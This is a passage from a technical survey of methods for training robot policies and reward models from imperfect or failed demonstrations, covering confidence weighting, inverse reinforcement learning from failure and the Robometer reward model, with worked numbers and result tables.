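Overconfidence has a similar effect. Suppose 80 clips show someone putting a cup on a low shelf, with a true score of 0.9 each, and 20 show the more awkward reach to a high shelf, with a true score of 0.3 each. The scores add up to 72 and 6, so the high-shelf clips should get 7.7% of the total weight. An overconfident detector ranks the clips in the same order but outputs 0.99 and 0.03. The sums are now 79.2 and 0.6, and the high-shelf clips get 0.75% of the weight, about a tenth of what they should. The average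 score only rises from 0.78 to 0.80, so checking the average would not reveal the problem. If the detector output scores of 1 and 0, the weighting would discard the high-shelf clips altogether.

Even correct scores do not guarantee the best policy. *CUPID* (2025) selects robot demonstrations by their estimated influence on the policy's success. On one of its tasks, the policy learned a brittle strategy from the higher-quality demonstrations.

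### Learning the weights from a few rankings

Human scores have a calibration problem of their own, since a cautious annotator may give the same demonstration a lower number than an optimistic one. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality*, therefore ask annotators only to rank a few demonstrations. Their method, CAIL, learns a weight for each pair by repeating three operations:

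1. It makes a trial update of the imitation network, using the current weights. The loss for this update is the "inner" loss.
2. It checks whether the reward implied by the trial network puts the ranked demonstrations in the right order. The errors make up the "outer" loss, and CAIL changes the weights in the direction that would have reduced it.
3. It goes back to the network as it was before the trial and makes a real update with the new weights.

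For imitation, CAIL uses adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a relative of GAIL whose discriminator contains an explicit reward function, so CAIL learns a reward as well as a policy. That reward affects CAIL's weights only through the ranking check, whereas a likelihood that models noisy choice can make the weights depend on the reward directly.

Zhang and colleagues collected 200 demonstrations for each task, ranging from near-optimal to worse than random, and ranked ten of them. On a simulated reaching task, CAIL's average return was −7.8, compared with −23.1 for 2IWIL and −4.3 for the best available policy. On the ant task, CAIL's lead over 2IWIL could be due to chance (p = 0.14). With CAIL, a real robot arm successfully carried a bottle past an obstacle in all 100 trials. CAIL's return on that task was −34, compared with −52 for 2IWIL and −598 for AIRL without weights.

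The comparison with 2IWIL also unintentionally tested the effect of badly scaled scores. 2IWIL needs numerical scores, so Zhang and colleagues spaced the ranked demonstrations evenly from 0 to 1, although neighbours in a ranking may differ a lot or hardly at all. On the reaching task, 2IWIL's return stayed between −34 and −23, with no clear upward trend as the number of scored demonstrations increased from two to all 200. CAIL reached −8.0 with two ranked demonstrations.

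A detector might be better used in this role, because it would only have to judge that one attempt went better than another, which is easier than giving a calibrated probability. In these experiments, though, the rankings were based on the true return, which accident labels would only partly match.

### Confidence from another environment

Any detector trained on internet videos learns from scenes unlike those where a robot will work. *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Adversarial Confidence Transfer* (Cao, Wang and Sadigh, 2022) reports the closest experiment to this situation. It uses scored demonstrations from one robot, the source, and unscored demonstrations from another, the target, which has different joints and sensors.

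They first trained an encoder, which turns each source pair into a vector, and a decoder, which predicts the score from the vector. They then froze both and trained a new encoder for the target robot. They also trained discriminators to distinguish source vectors from target vectors, while the new encoder learned to make the two indistinguishable. Other discriminators did the same with the predicted scores. To preserve the order of events, they compared short runs of consecutive steps as well as single steps. In a burger recipe, for example, the bottom bun always comes before the patty, and a comparison of single steps could confuse the two buns. Finally, they scored the target demonstrations with the new encoder and the old decoder, and used the scores as weights for imitation.

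In one test, the source was a simulated arm with seven working joints, and the target was the same arm with two joints disabled. The table gives success rates in percent for two mixtures of demonstrations.

| Source of the weights | Optimal and too slow | Optimal, off-centre and colliding |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain GAIL) | 42.8 | 21.2 |
| Matching vectors only | 31.2 | 37.6 |
| Matching vectors and scores | 59.6 | 42.0 |
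| Full method, with runs of steps | 92.8 | 52.4 |
| True scores | 100.0 | 59.6 |

The full method gets most of the benefit of true scores. But in the first mixture, weights from a poor match led to a worse policy than no weights, so a detector trained in another setting can make the policy worse, even if its scores were accurate there.

Cao and colleagues also changed the proportions of good and bad behaviour in the source data while leaving the target data alone. As the proportions diverged, the return on the ant fell modestly, from 1,525 to 1,346, which is encouraging for a detector trained mostly on failures. But the method assumes that every situation and action on one robot has a counterpart on the other, with corresponding consequences. This is plausible for two arms doing the same task, but not for a man missing a baseball and a robot loading a dishwasher.

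### When poor behaviour is the majority

Some methods estimate confidence from the training process instead of from labels. BCND (Sasaki and Yamashina, 2021) is a behavioural cloning method that gives high weight to actions the current policy is already likely to take. Common behaviour therefore gets more weight, which makes it even more likely. If the common behaviour is poor, the weights increasingly favour it.

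Wang, Du and Xu (2023), in *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, tested BCND on the ant task with different proportions of optimal demonstrations. It clearly beat plain behaviour cloning when half the demonstrations were optimal, but did worse when less than a quarter were. WGAIL, a related method that bases its weights partly on the discriminator, performed best of all at one half but no better than unweighted GAIL below a quarter. Sojib and Begum's filter, BED, also relies on most of the demonstrations being good.

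Wang and colleagues' own method, UID, does not estimate confidence for each demonstration. Its discriminator treats the demonstrations as a mixture and sets aside a share that resembles the policy's current behaviour. An untrained policy behaves badly, so the rest is better than average. UID continued to outperform GAIL as the data got worse, but according to Wang and colleagues' analysis, it ends up imitating the whole mixture if training runs to completion.

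Good behaviour can easily be in the minority. Wang and colleagues also used ten recordings of people fitting a nut over a peg with a simulated robot, and counted only three as optimal. A collection of fail videos would contain an even smaller share of good behaviour.

Guessing the proportion of good data in advance is risky too. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) describes a scoring model that takes an expected level of expertise as a setting. When about a tenth of the ant demonstrations were good and the setting was 0.4 or lower, the model labelled every demonstration as suboptimal, which was about 90% accurate but left no demonstrations to imitate.

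### Weights compared with filters

*Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations* (2025) makes a theoretical case for weights over filters. It argues that a yes-or-no filter ignores uncertainty in the estimate of a demonstration's quality and makes training change abruptly when a demonstration crosses the threshold.

Yan, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining*, put the choice to a direct test. They trained three vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, on 5,000 simulated demonstrations by human operators. They then fine-tuned each model on 24 new tasks and ran 1,200 trials per configuration. Quality meant progress towards the goal. They used the same quality scores in three ways:

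- As weights, equal to exp(10Δ) with a cap of 2, where Δ is the progress made over ten frames. A stretch with no progress has a weight of 1, and one that loses a fifth of the progress scale has a weight of 0.14.
- As a filter that kept the better half of the data.
- As a tag from 1 to 5 added to the instruction, with the robot asked for quality 5 at test time.

The best method varied by model. For the strongest model, π0.5, weights and tags did about equally well on average, and both beat the filter. For X-VLA, the filter and the weights did better than tags, while SmolVLA did best with tags. The filter's value also depended on how progress was defined. On X-VLA, filtering short stretches by one definition did 2.6 percentage points better than using a random half of the data, and filtering them by the other did 3.0 points worse.

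The flaws in these demonstrations were mostly hesitation and detours, and Yan and colleagues evaluated policies rather than rewards. For accidents, weighting is probably most useful when the detector is uncertain but its probabilities are roughly right. With a detector as error-prone as the 2019 Oops! baseline, a moderate weight at least keeps some of the good material that a filter would discard.

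Down-weighting a demonstration cannot turn it into evidence against the behavior it shows. A demonstration of dropping a cup still slightly favors dropping cups at a weight of 0.05, and has no influence at a weight of zero.

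## Failed demonstrations as behaviour to avoid: inverse reinforcement learning from failure

A learner that counts a failure as evidence against the behaviour it shows has to avoid that behaviour. Grollman and Billard (2011) made an early attempt to do this with robots in *Donut as I do*. They treat a person's failed attempt as an example of what not to do, so the robot tries movements near the person's without repeating them. A companion paper from the same year, *Imitation and Reinforcement Learning from Failed Demonstrations*, sets out the mechanism and tests it on two tasks.

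The robot follows a rule that gives a velocity for each position of its arm. A model uses the failed demonstrations to estimate how probable each velocity is at each position. Usually this estimate is a mixture of bell curves that peak at the velocities people used. Grollman and Billard replace each bell curve with a "donut" distribution, which can have a dip in the middle and a peak on either side. The robot then moves at the most probable velocity, which lies close to the failed one.

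The size of the hole depends on how much the demonstrations disagree. If V is the variance of the velocities at a given position, the exploration setting is

$$\varepsilon = 1 - \frac{1}{1+\lVert V\rVert}.$$

Where the demonstrations agree exactly, ε is 0 and the robot copies them. Where the variance is 1, ε is 0.5, and ε approaches 1 as the demonstrations diverge. This rule assumes that the person is trying to do the task and tries to correct their failures. If both assumptions hold, the parts that every attempt shares are probably right, and the parts that vary are the ones the person thought needed changing.

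Grollman and Billard had a robot tip a foam block onto its end and launch a ball into a basket, starting from two failed demonstrations each time. They also scored each of the robot's trials and gave better trials more weight. The robot needed an average of 4.3 trials to stand the block up, compared with 4.6 for PoWER, an existing method that varies all parts of the movement equally. For the basket, the averages were 7.7 and 11.0, but from only three pairs of demonstrations. The difference in consistency was clearer, with a standard deviation of 0.48 trials for the block, compared with 2.17 for PoWER. *Learning from Failed Demonstrations in Unreliable Systems*, a later extension to robot ping-pong, also found that people's failed attempts led to faster learning than a random strategy.

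The donut method works when the failed demonstrations differ from one another. If everyone throws the ball short by the same amount, the variance is small and the robot copies the short throw. The method also produces only a policy, not a reward that another robot could use.

### Adding failures to inverse reinforcement learning

Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, use failures to infer a reward. Their method, IRLF, assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of a situation and action, such as whether a robot is touching an obstacle:

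$$R(s,a) = \sum_k w_k\,\phi_k(s,a).$$

The learner has to find the weights w. Under such a reward, a policy's value depends only on its feature expectations, meaning the average total of each feature over an attempt. For a set D of N successful demonstrations, each h steps long, these averages are

$$\tilde\mu^D_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\tau\in D}\sum_{t=1}^{h}\phi_k(s_t,a_t).$$

A policy with the same feature expectations as the demonstrations earns as much reward as they do, whatever the true weights are. Many policies usually meet this condition. Maximum causal entropy IRL (Ziebart, 2010) chooses the one whose actions are most random, so it adds no preferences among actions beyond those needed to match the demonstrations. "Causal" means that each action can depend on past situations but not on future ones. As Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) explain in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation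 Learning*, this stops the learner from seeking out places where the environment itself is unpredictable. The resulting policy has the noisy-rationality form with β = 1, and its action values account for the randomness of later actions.

IRLF adds a set F of failed demonstrations. Shiarlis and colleagues first considered requiring a minimum distance from the failures on every feature, but that condition is awkward to optimise. They settled on this programme, in which H(π) is the causal entropy of the policy:

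$$\max_{\pi,\theta,z}\; H(\pi) + \sum_k \theta_k z_k - \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \mu^\pi_k|_D = \tilde\mu^D_k, \qquad \mu^\pi_k|_F - \tilde\mu^F_k = z_k \quad\text{for every } k.$$

The subscripts D and F mean that the policy starts from the same situations as the demonstrations in that set. The first constraint makes the policy match the successes. The second defines z as the gap between the policy and the failures on each feature. θ sets how much each gap adds to the objective.

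The last term in the objective, the regulariser, discourages large values of θ. Without it, enlarging θ could raise the objective without limit. For a given gap z, the best θ is z/λ, and substituting this into the objective gives a bonus of ‖z‖²/(2λ). IRLF therefore rewards the squared distance from the failures, in either direction, and more strongly when λ is small. The regulariser keeps this bonus finite but does not make the problem convex, because maximising a squared distance can produce several local optima.

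Training repeats a short cycle. IRLF computes the policy for its current reward, works out that policy's feature expectations, and updates two sets of weights, with η as a step size:

$$w^D \leftarrow w^D - \eta\,(\mu^\pi|_D - \tilde\mu^D), \qquad w^F \leftarrow \frac{\mu^\pi|_F - \tilde\mu^F}{\lambda}.$$

The reward for the next round uses the sum of the success and failure weights. Suppose the failed attempts average one collision each, the current policy averages 0.2, and λ is 2. The failure weight for collisions is then −0.4, so collisions are penalised. If the failed attempts also reached the target 0.9 times on average and the policy reaches it 0.8 times, the failure weight for reaching the target is only −0.05, and the updates from successes can outweigh it. IRLF can therefore use attempts that went wrong in one respect and right in others.

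The failure weights jump straight to their new values while the success weights move in small steps, so training can oscillate. Shiarlis and colleagues reduce the oscillation by starting with a large λ, which makes the failures almost irrelevant, and shrinking it each round until it reaches a fixed minimum.

The constraint on successes limits what the failures can add. If both sets start from the same mix of situations and use the same features, matching the successes already fixes the policy's feature expectations. The gaps z are then constants, so the failures can affect how quickly training reaches the best policy but not which policy is best. The failures can affect which policy is best if they start from different situations, or if the designer describes them with different features, which IRLF allows.

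### Failures staged for the test

The first tests used a simulated robot that had to reach a target while avoiding a moving obstacle. Twenty yes-or-no features recorded its position relative to both. Shiarlis and colleagues wrote one reward for successes and another for failures, and generated each set of demonstrations from the best policy for its reward. They compared IRLF with ordinary maximum causal entropy IRL over 60 rounds of training, in three scenarios:

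- In the "contrasting" scenario, the successes reached the target and avoided the obstacle, while the failures sought the obstacle out. IRLF learned faster and better by the success reward, and about equally well by the failure reward.
- In the "overlapping" scenario, the failures sought out the target as well as the obstacle. IRLF still beat ordinary IRL by the success reward and went to the target quickly.
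- In the "complementary" scenario, the successes ignored the obstacle and only the failures showed that it mattered. IRLF's policy scored even lower on the failure reward than the successful demonstrations did.

In the contrasting scenario, IRLF still performed better when the successes covered 2,000 starting situations instead of five. In the main tests, the successes and failures seem to have started from the same situations, so some of IRLF's advantage there may come from learning faster.

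In a second simulation, an agent in a factory with 512 possible states had to clean, paint and join two parts. IRLF came very close to the value of the original policy. The third test used 47 recordings of an expert driving a telepresence robot towards one person while avoiding another, in an area five metres square. For safety, the 59 failures came from a simulator, where the driver deliberately ran into people, followed them or stood beside them.

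Nobody knew the true reward for this task, so Shiarlis and colleagues ran ordinary IRL on each set of demonstrations and treated the two learned rewards as the true ones. They then used these rewards to generate new demonstrations for the comparison. Over six runs, IRLF did substantially better on the success reward, but the methods were about equal on the failure reward, apparently because imitating good driving was enough to avoid bad driving. The researchers did not run the learned policy on a robot.

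The failing policies competently pursued bad goals, and the person in the simulator meant to break the rules, so none of these failures was an accident. Someone who accidentally drops a cup while trying to shelve it has the same goal as someone who succeeds, so the two recordings may differ very little. The experiments show that IRLF can distinguish good goals from bad ones, which is easier than distinguishing a successful attempt from one that failed through bad luck.

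### Which moment to blame

Real failures can resemble successes until near the end. Xie, Li and Zhang report in *Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that failed grasps often differed from good ones only in the last few steps, when the fingers touched the object slightly away from a stable grip. A learner that penalised the whole recording would also penalise reaching for the object.

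Time-Weighted Contrastive Reward Learning, which Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) introduce in *TW-CRL*, puts most of the blame on later steps. It relies on the idea of a trap state, from which no action can lead to the goal. For example, a robot that has to push an object across a table is in a trap state once the object falls off. Li and colleagues assume that every failed attempt ends in a trap state, and give step t of a T-step attempt the weight

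$$w(t) = 1-(1-p_t)^{t}, \qquad p_t = \frac{e^{\alpha t}-1}{e^{\alpha T}-1}.$$

Here p_t is the chance of entering a trap at step t, and a larger α shifts the weight towards the end. With T = 10 and α = 0.5, the weights at steps 2, 5 and 8 are 0.02, 0.33 and 0.97. A network then learns to predict +w(t) for each state in a successful attempt and −w(t) for each state in a failed one. If a state appears equally often in both and at the same step, the labels cancel and its reward is zero.

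w(t) is better understood as a rule of thumb than as the probability that the attempt is already in a trap state, which is how Li and colleagues present it. They derive the formula for a constant chance of entering a trap at each step, then substitute a chance that grows over time. Compounding the growing chances step by step would give 0.15 at step 5 instead of 0.33.

The method nevertheless did well in simulation. The agent began with successful demonstrations and collected failures from its own attempts during training. In a maze with hidden traps, it reached an average return of 253, compared with 196 for the next-best method, SASR, which also uses failures. In a more complex maze, it reached 201, compared with 114 for the next best. On a simple reaching task, maximum-entropy IRL without failures did just as well. Fixing the weights at +1 and −1 slowed learning in both mazes and lowered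 the final return, as did leaving out either the successes or the failures.

Weighting states by time works poorly when the attempt continues after the accident. If someone drops a cup and then kneels to gather the pieces, TW-CRL penalises the kneeling more than the drop. It also gives its largest penalty to the last state of an attempt that ran out of time, even if the robot was one step from the goal. An accident label could improve on this by marking when the accident happened. A weight centred on that moment would penalise the drop but not the kneeling, although it would still miss a bad decision made earlier.

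### Learning from a small number of failures

Serious failures may be rare, and a robot may not be able to produce more of them safely. Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, consider a learner that has only recorded data and cannot practise. Their method, ContraDICE, uses a few good demonstrations, a few bad ones and a large unlabelled collection. It looks for a policy that minimises

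$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d^\pi\,\|\,d^G) - \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d^\pi\,\|\,d^B),$$

where d gives how often each pair of situation and action occurs under the learned policy π, the good behaviour G or the bad behaviour B. The first Kullback–Leibler divergence pulls the policy towards the good behaviour, and the second pushes it away from the bad.

ContraDICE's objective is convex as long as α is at most 1, although subtracting one convex function from another usually gives a function that is not convex. Both divergences contain the same curved term, the sum of d^π log d^π, and the rest of each is linear in d^π, so the subtraction leaves 1 − α of the curved term. ContraDICE therefore has the guarantee that IRLF's regulariser does not provide, but the limit on α means that failures can never count for more than successes.

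ContraDICE trains two classifiers to estimate how much more common each pair is in the good and bad data than in a reference collection U, which combines the good and unlabelled data. If g is the ratio for the good data and b the ratio for the bad, the pair's score is

$$\Psi = \log g - \alpha \log b.$$

At α = 1, the task becomes ordinary reinforcement learning with Ψ as the reward. At α = 0.5, a pair that is twice as common in the good data as in U, and half as common in the bad data as in U, scores 1.04. A pair that is twice as common in both datasets as in U still scores 0.35, so steps that successes and failures share can keep some credit.

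Hoang and colleagues tested ContraDICE on 18 combinations of simulated data. Each had one good demonstration and either 10 or 25 bad ones, and the unlabelled data contained between 1 and 100 further expert demonstrations. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is roughly expert level, ContraDICE averaged 94.1 with the bad data and 78.8 without it, and it scored higher with the bad data in all 18 cases. They also report that it still performed well with a single bad demonstration, but the 15-point gain comes from the larger sets. A simpler method they adapted to use the same three kinds of data averaged only 9.2, so adding failures to an existing algorithm can give very poor results.

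The bad demonstrations were lower-quality runs from standard benchmarks, with correct labels. Hoang and colleagues leave noisy labels to future work, but they are a serious problem for accident detectors. When accidents are rare, most of the clips a detector flags can show intentional behaviour. A filter would discard those good clips, whereas ContraDICE would put them in the bad set and push the policy away from them.

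### What a failure rules out

A failure shows that something was wrong with an attempt, but often not what the person should have done instead. Xie and colleagues express this geometrically within Bayesian IRL. They also use a weighted sum of features, so the value of an action is ω·μ(s,a), where ω contains the weights and μ(s,a) the discounted feature totals that the agent can expect after taking action a in situation s. If the demonstrated action a was the best one available, then for every alternative a′,

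$$\omega\cdot\big(\mu(s,a)-\mu(s,a')\big)\ge 0.$$

Each inequality is a half-space constraint, meaning that it divides the space of possible weights in two and keeps one side. For example, if the only features are "cup on the shelf" and "cup on the floor", putting the cup on the shelf implies that the shelf's weight is at least as large as the floor's.

If every step of a successful demonstration was optimal, the true reward weights satisfy all the inequalities derived from it, so they lie in the region where the corresponding half-spaces overlap. The same calculation for a failed demonstration gives the region of weights under which the failed actions would have been optimal. The true weights should lie outside that region, but this implies only that at least one of the inequalities is false, without identifying which.

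Xie and colleagues do not exclude the region outright. For each candidate reward, they find a policy and compare the half-spaces that its actions would produce with those from the demonstrations. They measure the angles between the boundaries of the half-spaces and combine them into a score ΔU, which is high when the policy resembles the successes and differs from the failures. The likelihood of the candidate is then proportional to

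$$\exp\Big(\alpha\sum_{D\,\cup\,F}Q(s,a) + \beta\,\Delta U\Big).$$

The sum runs over the failed demonstrations as well as the successful ones, so only ΔU distinguishes between them.

Because ΔU can be misleading early in training, a variant of the method adds a multiple of the absolute value of ΔU, which eventually cancels ΔU whenever it is negative. If a candidate fits the failures better than the successes, the calculation reverts to ordinary Bayesian IRL on the combined demonstrations.

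Of the IRL studies here, this experiment is the closest to learning from accidents, because its failures happened while people were trying to succeed. They used virtual-reality controllers to make a simulated robot grasp a block or a mug, and a physics engine determined whether each attempt succeeded. They failed 33 of 120 attempts with the block and 44 of 120 with the mug. The table gives the percentage error in the rewards earned by each method's grasps, compared with those of people's successful grasps. The ratios are of successes to failures in the training data.

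| Method | Block, 1:1 | Block, 4:1 | Mug, 1:1 | Mug, 4:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian IRL with failures | 1.30 | 0.82 | 5.88 | 3.93 |
| Same, with the safeguard | 0.90 | 0.84 | 3.95 | 2.53 |
| Semi-supervised IRL | 2.17 | 1.18 | 5.98 | 5.26 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL, successes only | 4.33 | 4.13 | 6.10 | 6.04 |
| Bayesian IRL, successes only | 8.00 | 7.20 | 9.67 | 9.09 |

Using failures clearly helped, but semi-supervised IRL, which accepts failures without treating them as behaviour to avoid, achieved much of the same improvement on the block. The measure also favours staying close to the successes, because Xie and colleagues defined the true reward by the regions that successful grasps passed through.

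### Accidents that people welcome or accept

All of these methods start from failure labels, but an accident can also happen during a successful attempt. For example, a person might fumble a cup, catch it and put it on the shelf. If an accident detector added that recording to the failure set, IRLF would treat the catch and the placement as behaviour to avoid.

Some accidents also turn out well. A cook who knocks chilli into a sauce may like the result and add it on purpose next time. The accident label is correct, since the cook did not mean to do it, but a learner that avoids the outcome would be avoiding something the cook likes. The cook's next attempt is better evidence of what the cook wants. Grollman and Billard assume that people try to correct their failures, but this cook repeats the accident. Their donut would copy the repeated movement, which is right here. It would also copy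 a cook who keeps adding too much salt without noticing, which is wrong, and the recordings might not show the difference.

An accepted risk is harder to handle, because the person dislikes the accident but still chooses the action that led to it. A skateboarder practising a jump might fall nine times and land it once, with much the same run-up each time. If each state in the run-up always appears at the same step, TW-CRL averages nine labels of −w(t) and one of +w(t), giving that state a reward of −0.8w(t). The penalty is small at the start of the run-up and grows towards take-off. A robot that can't yet land the jump may therefore learn to stay off the ramp, although the skateboarder's persistence suggests that landing is worth the falls.

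IRLF offers some protection here, because its policy still has to match the successful attempt, including the run-up. ContraDICE can also give shared steps a positive score when α is below 1. Neither method infers how bad a fall is. Shiarlis and colleagues control the influence of failures through λ, Hoang and colleagues choose α separately for each task, and Xie and colleagues set β to 100. If the designer makes this influence too strong, the robot will be more cautious than the people it learned from.

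To set the penalty, a learner needs to know which jumps people choose to attempt, how often they fall, and when they give up. A learner that uses only the falls ignores those choices. It can make the weaker assumption that a failure is only worse than a success at the same task, as the Robometer reward model does.

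## Ranking failures below successes: the Robometer reward model

Robometer's training only requires a label for which of two attempts was worse, so it can use failed attempts that have no scores of their own.

### The missing progress labels

The t/T rule for labelling progress in successful videos doesn't work for failures. If someone carries a cup most of the way to a shelf and drops it, progress rises and then collapses, and a person would have to score each frame. According to *Robometer*, this is why reward models have made so little use of the many failed attempts that robots produce.

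A simpler option is to score each attempt 1 for success and 0 for failure, but robots learn less from such scores. In simulation, Lee and colleagues trained some reward models to predict success or failure and others to predict progress. Policies trained on predicted progress did nearly as well as those trained on the simulator's true success signal, while policies trained on predicted success did much worse.

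Rankings had already proved useful in a different setting. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced T-REX, which learns from demonstrations that someone has ordered from worst to best. It trains a network r to score individual states so that better demonstrations have higher totals. For a worse demonstration τᵢ and a better one τⱼ, the network's probability that τⱼ is better is

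$$P(\tau_i \prec \tau_j) = \frac{\exp \sum_{s\in\tau_j} r(s)}{\exp \sum_{s\in\tau_i} r(s) + \exp \sum_{s\in\tau_j} r(s)}.$$

Training raises this probability for every ranked pair. For example, if the totals are 1 and 3, the probability is 0.88. A reward of zero everywhere fits any demonstrations in ordinary IRL, but here it gives every pair a probability of 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

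Brown and colleagues report that policies trained on these rewards often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration. The demonstrations for their simulated walking robots came from the early, worse attempts of an agent that was still learning.

To get more training pairs, T-REX cuts short snippets from demonstrations and gives each one the rank of the demonstration it came from. This could mislead a learner about accidents, since a snippet of someone carrying a cup well would rank low if they dropped it later. Similar snippets from successful attempts would offset some of these errors.

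### Three losses

T-REX learns only which totals should be higher, so it does not fix the scale of the reward. Robometer fixes the scale with progress labels from successful videos and uses rankings for the rest. It starts from a vision-language model with four billion parameters and adds three outputs. Training minimises the sum of their losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{progress}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{success}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}}.$$

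- **Progress.** For each frame of a successful video, the model spreads its probability over ten levels between 0 and 1. The loss is the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the target t/T, which is split between the two nearest levels. The average level, weighted by probability, serves as the reward for that frame.
- **Success.** For each frame, the model also predicts whether the task is complete. The target is 1 at the end of a successful video and 0 before it. Training skips frames just before completion, where even a person might be unsure.
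- **Preference.** The model sees an instruction and two videos, and predicts which video carries out the instruction better. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right answer.

Most failed attempts have no progress targets, so they affect training only through the preference loss. Robometer's preference and progress outputs share only the underlying network, so its rankings and rewards are less closely linked than in T-REX, which can improve its rankings only by changing its rewards.

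In one comparison, Robometer ranked attempts better when it saw both videos together than when it was trained to score each video separately and then compare the scores, as T-REX does. The measure was Kendall's τ, which is 1 if a model puts every pair of attempts at the same task in the right order and −1 if it reverses them all. The version that saw both videos together reached 0.64, and the version that scored them separately reached 0.33.

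But a model can rank attempts well and still give poor rewards. *Event2Reward* (2026) trained a model with separate preference and progress outputs. Its preference output picked the success over the failure in 92.6% of pairs when the success came first and 99.3% when it came second. When policies learned from its progress scores, the average area under their evaluation curves was only 19.4%. A version trained on progress relations instead of preferences reached 36.7%.

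### Where the pairs come from

Robometer's developers construct the preference pairs automatically, in three ways:

- **Different outcomes.** They pair two attempts at the same task, such as an expert demonstration and a failure, and label the expert's as better. If people have given the attempts partial scores, the higher score wins.
- **Different tasks.** They pair videos of two tasks and show the model the instruction for one of them. The matching video wins, and the other gets a progress target of 0 throughout.
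- **Rewound videos.** They play part of a successful video forwards and then backwards, and rank it below the normal version. For example, a 100-frame video might run from frame 20 to frame 80 and back to frame 50. Its progress targets would rise from 0.2 to 0.8 and then fall to 0.5.

Every video in a pair has eight frames, so the model can't use length as a clue to quality.

Unlike these pairs, the changed instructions that Lee and colleagues use to train their RoboReward model allow partial credit. A language model writes instructions that the video fulfils only partly or not at all, and a vision-language model checks the scores. For instance, the video of the pepper going into the pot earns some credit for "place pepper in the shelf" because the robot moved the pepper. Robometer's pairs of different tasks, however, don't depend on a language model's judgment of what counts as a near miss.

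Liang and colleagues argue that changed instructions teach a model to tell tasks apart, which is different from noticing that a robot has put the right object in the wrong place. Robometer's results suggest that telling tasks apart is easier. Its preference output was right for 97.6% of pairs that showed different tasks, but for only 82.5% of pairs that showed a good and a bad attempt at the same task.

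### Robot failures, but no human ones

Robometer's training collection, RBM-1M, contains 1,059,370 trajectories from people and 21 kinds of robot. A trajectory here means a video paired with an instruction, so one long recording can count several times. About 140,000 of the trajectories (13%) come from datasets that mix successes with failures, and nearly three quarters of those were recorded in simulators.

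All the failure datasets that *Robometer* lists show robots. The largest source of purely human video is EPIC-Kitchens, with 37,030 clips. The developers use it only for preferences, because its descriptions and end times are imprecise. The clips have no labels for success or failure, so they can only appear in pairs of different tasks or as rewound videos. A dropped spoon, for example, would count in training as part of doing the task correctly.

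Robometer is therefore only indirect evidence about what accident labels on human video could do. Adding Oops! clips to its training would not be straightforward, because they come without instructions or matching successes. If all the human failures came from fail compilations and all the successes from elsewhere, the model could also learn to recognise the compilations rather than the failures. To discourage this kind of shortcut, both videos come from the same dataset in half of Robometer's different-task pairs.

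### What the failures add

The developers tested Robometer on robot videos from three universities. None of the compared models had seen these videos in training. (The paper's text gives 976 trajectories, but one of its tables gives 571.) The developers report an average gain of 14% in rank correlation over earlier models, and a relative gain of 32% in distinguishing successful attempts from worse ones. The 32% appears to come from comparing Robometer's Kendall's τ of 0.66 with RoboReward's 0.50, but the paper's tables list 0.64 for Robometer, which would make the gain 28%. If there were no ties, a τ of 0.64 would mean that the model ordered 82% of pairs correctly, and 0.50 would mean 75%.

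Some of this advantage comes from more data. Trained only on RoboReward's data, Robometer scored 0.55, so the training method accounts for about a third of the improvement.

The developers also trained versions without preferences and without failures. The table shows how well each version ranked attempts and the average gap between its final rewards for successes and failures. LIBERO-90 is a set of simulated tasks.

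| Training | LIBERO-90, τ | LIBERO-90, gap | University videos, τ | University videos, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Progress and preferences, no failures | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Progress and preferences, with failures | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

On the university videos, most of the improvement in τ came from preference rankings made without any failed attempts, which raised it by 0.23. Adding failures raised it by another 0.10. The usual measure for reward models, correlation with elapsed time, would not have shown the improvement, because it was between 0.93 and 0.95 for all three versions.

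In simulation, the failures contributed more than the preferences did, but the test favoured them. The developers made the training failures by replaying successful demonstrations with random noise added to each action, and they seem to have made the test failures the same way. The failures also more than doubled the training set for this experiment, from 1,709 trajectories to 3,638. Random noise imitates a slip reasonably well, but not a repeated error, such as a person misjudging the same shelf every time.

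The developers also removed one source of pairs at a time and measured τ on the university videos. τ fell from 0.64 to 0.59 without pairs with different outcomes, to 0.56 without pairs with different tasks, and to 0.48 without rewound videos. Real failures contributed less than artificial ones, although rewinding may also have helped through the progress loss, because only rewound videos have progress targets that fall.

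On two simulated tasks, closing a drawer and closing a microwave, policies also learned faster from the Robometer version trained with failures than from either version trained without them.

The developers then trained a real robot arm to take a bowl out of a dish rack. Its success rate rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer's rewards and to 55% with rewards from the smaller RoboReward model, which often gave the top score when the arm picked up the wrong object. Lee and colleagues tested their larger RoboReward model on two other tasks, where success rates rose from 5% to 50% and from 10% to 80%. With rewards from a person, the rates reached 75% and 90%. Each success rate comes from 20 trials.

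A higher success rate can hide other problems. Liang and colleagues cite a test called CriticHack, in which training a policy on a fixed reward model could increase wrong-object failures as well as successes.

Rankings of whole attempts also don't show when an attempt went wrong. In Liang and colleagues' own tests, the tenth of attempts that Robometer scored highest contained about twice as many fully completed attempts as a random tenth would. But Robometer detected only 26% of the moments when a robot lost progress, and only 18% of the losses it reported were real. The smaller RoboReward model detected 4% of those moments.

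If a label marked when the accident happened in a failed attempt, trainers could set progress targets that rise until that point and a lower target after it. Someone would still have to judge how much progress the accident undid.

### A careful failure and a lucky success

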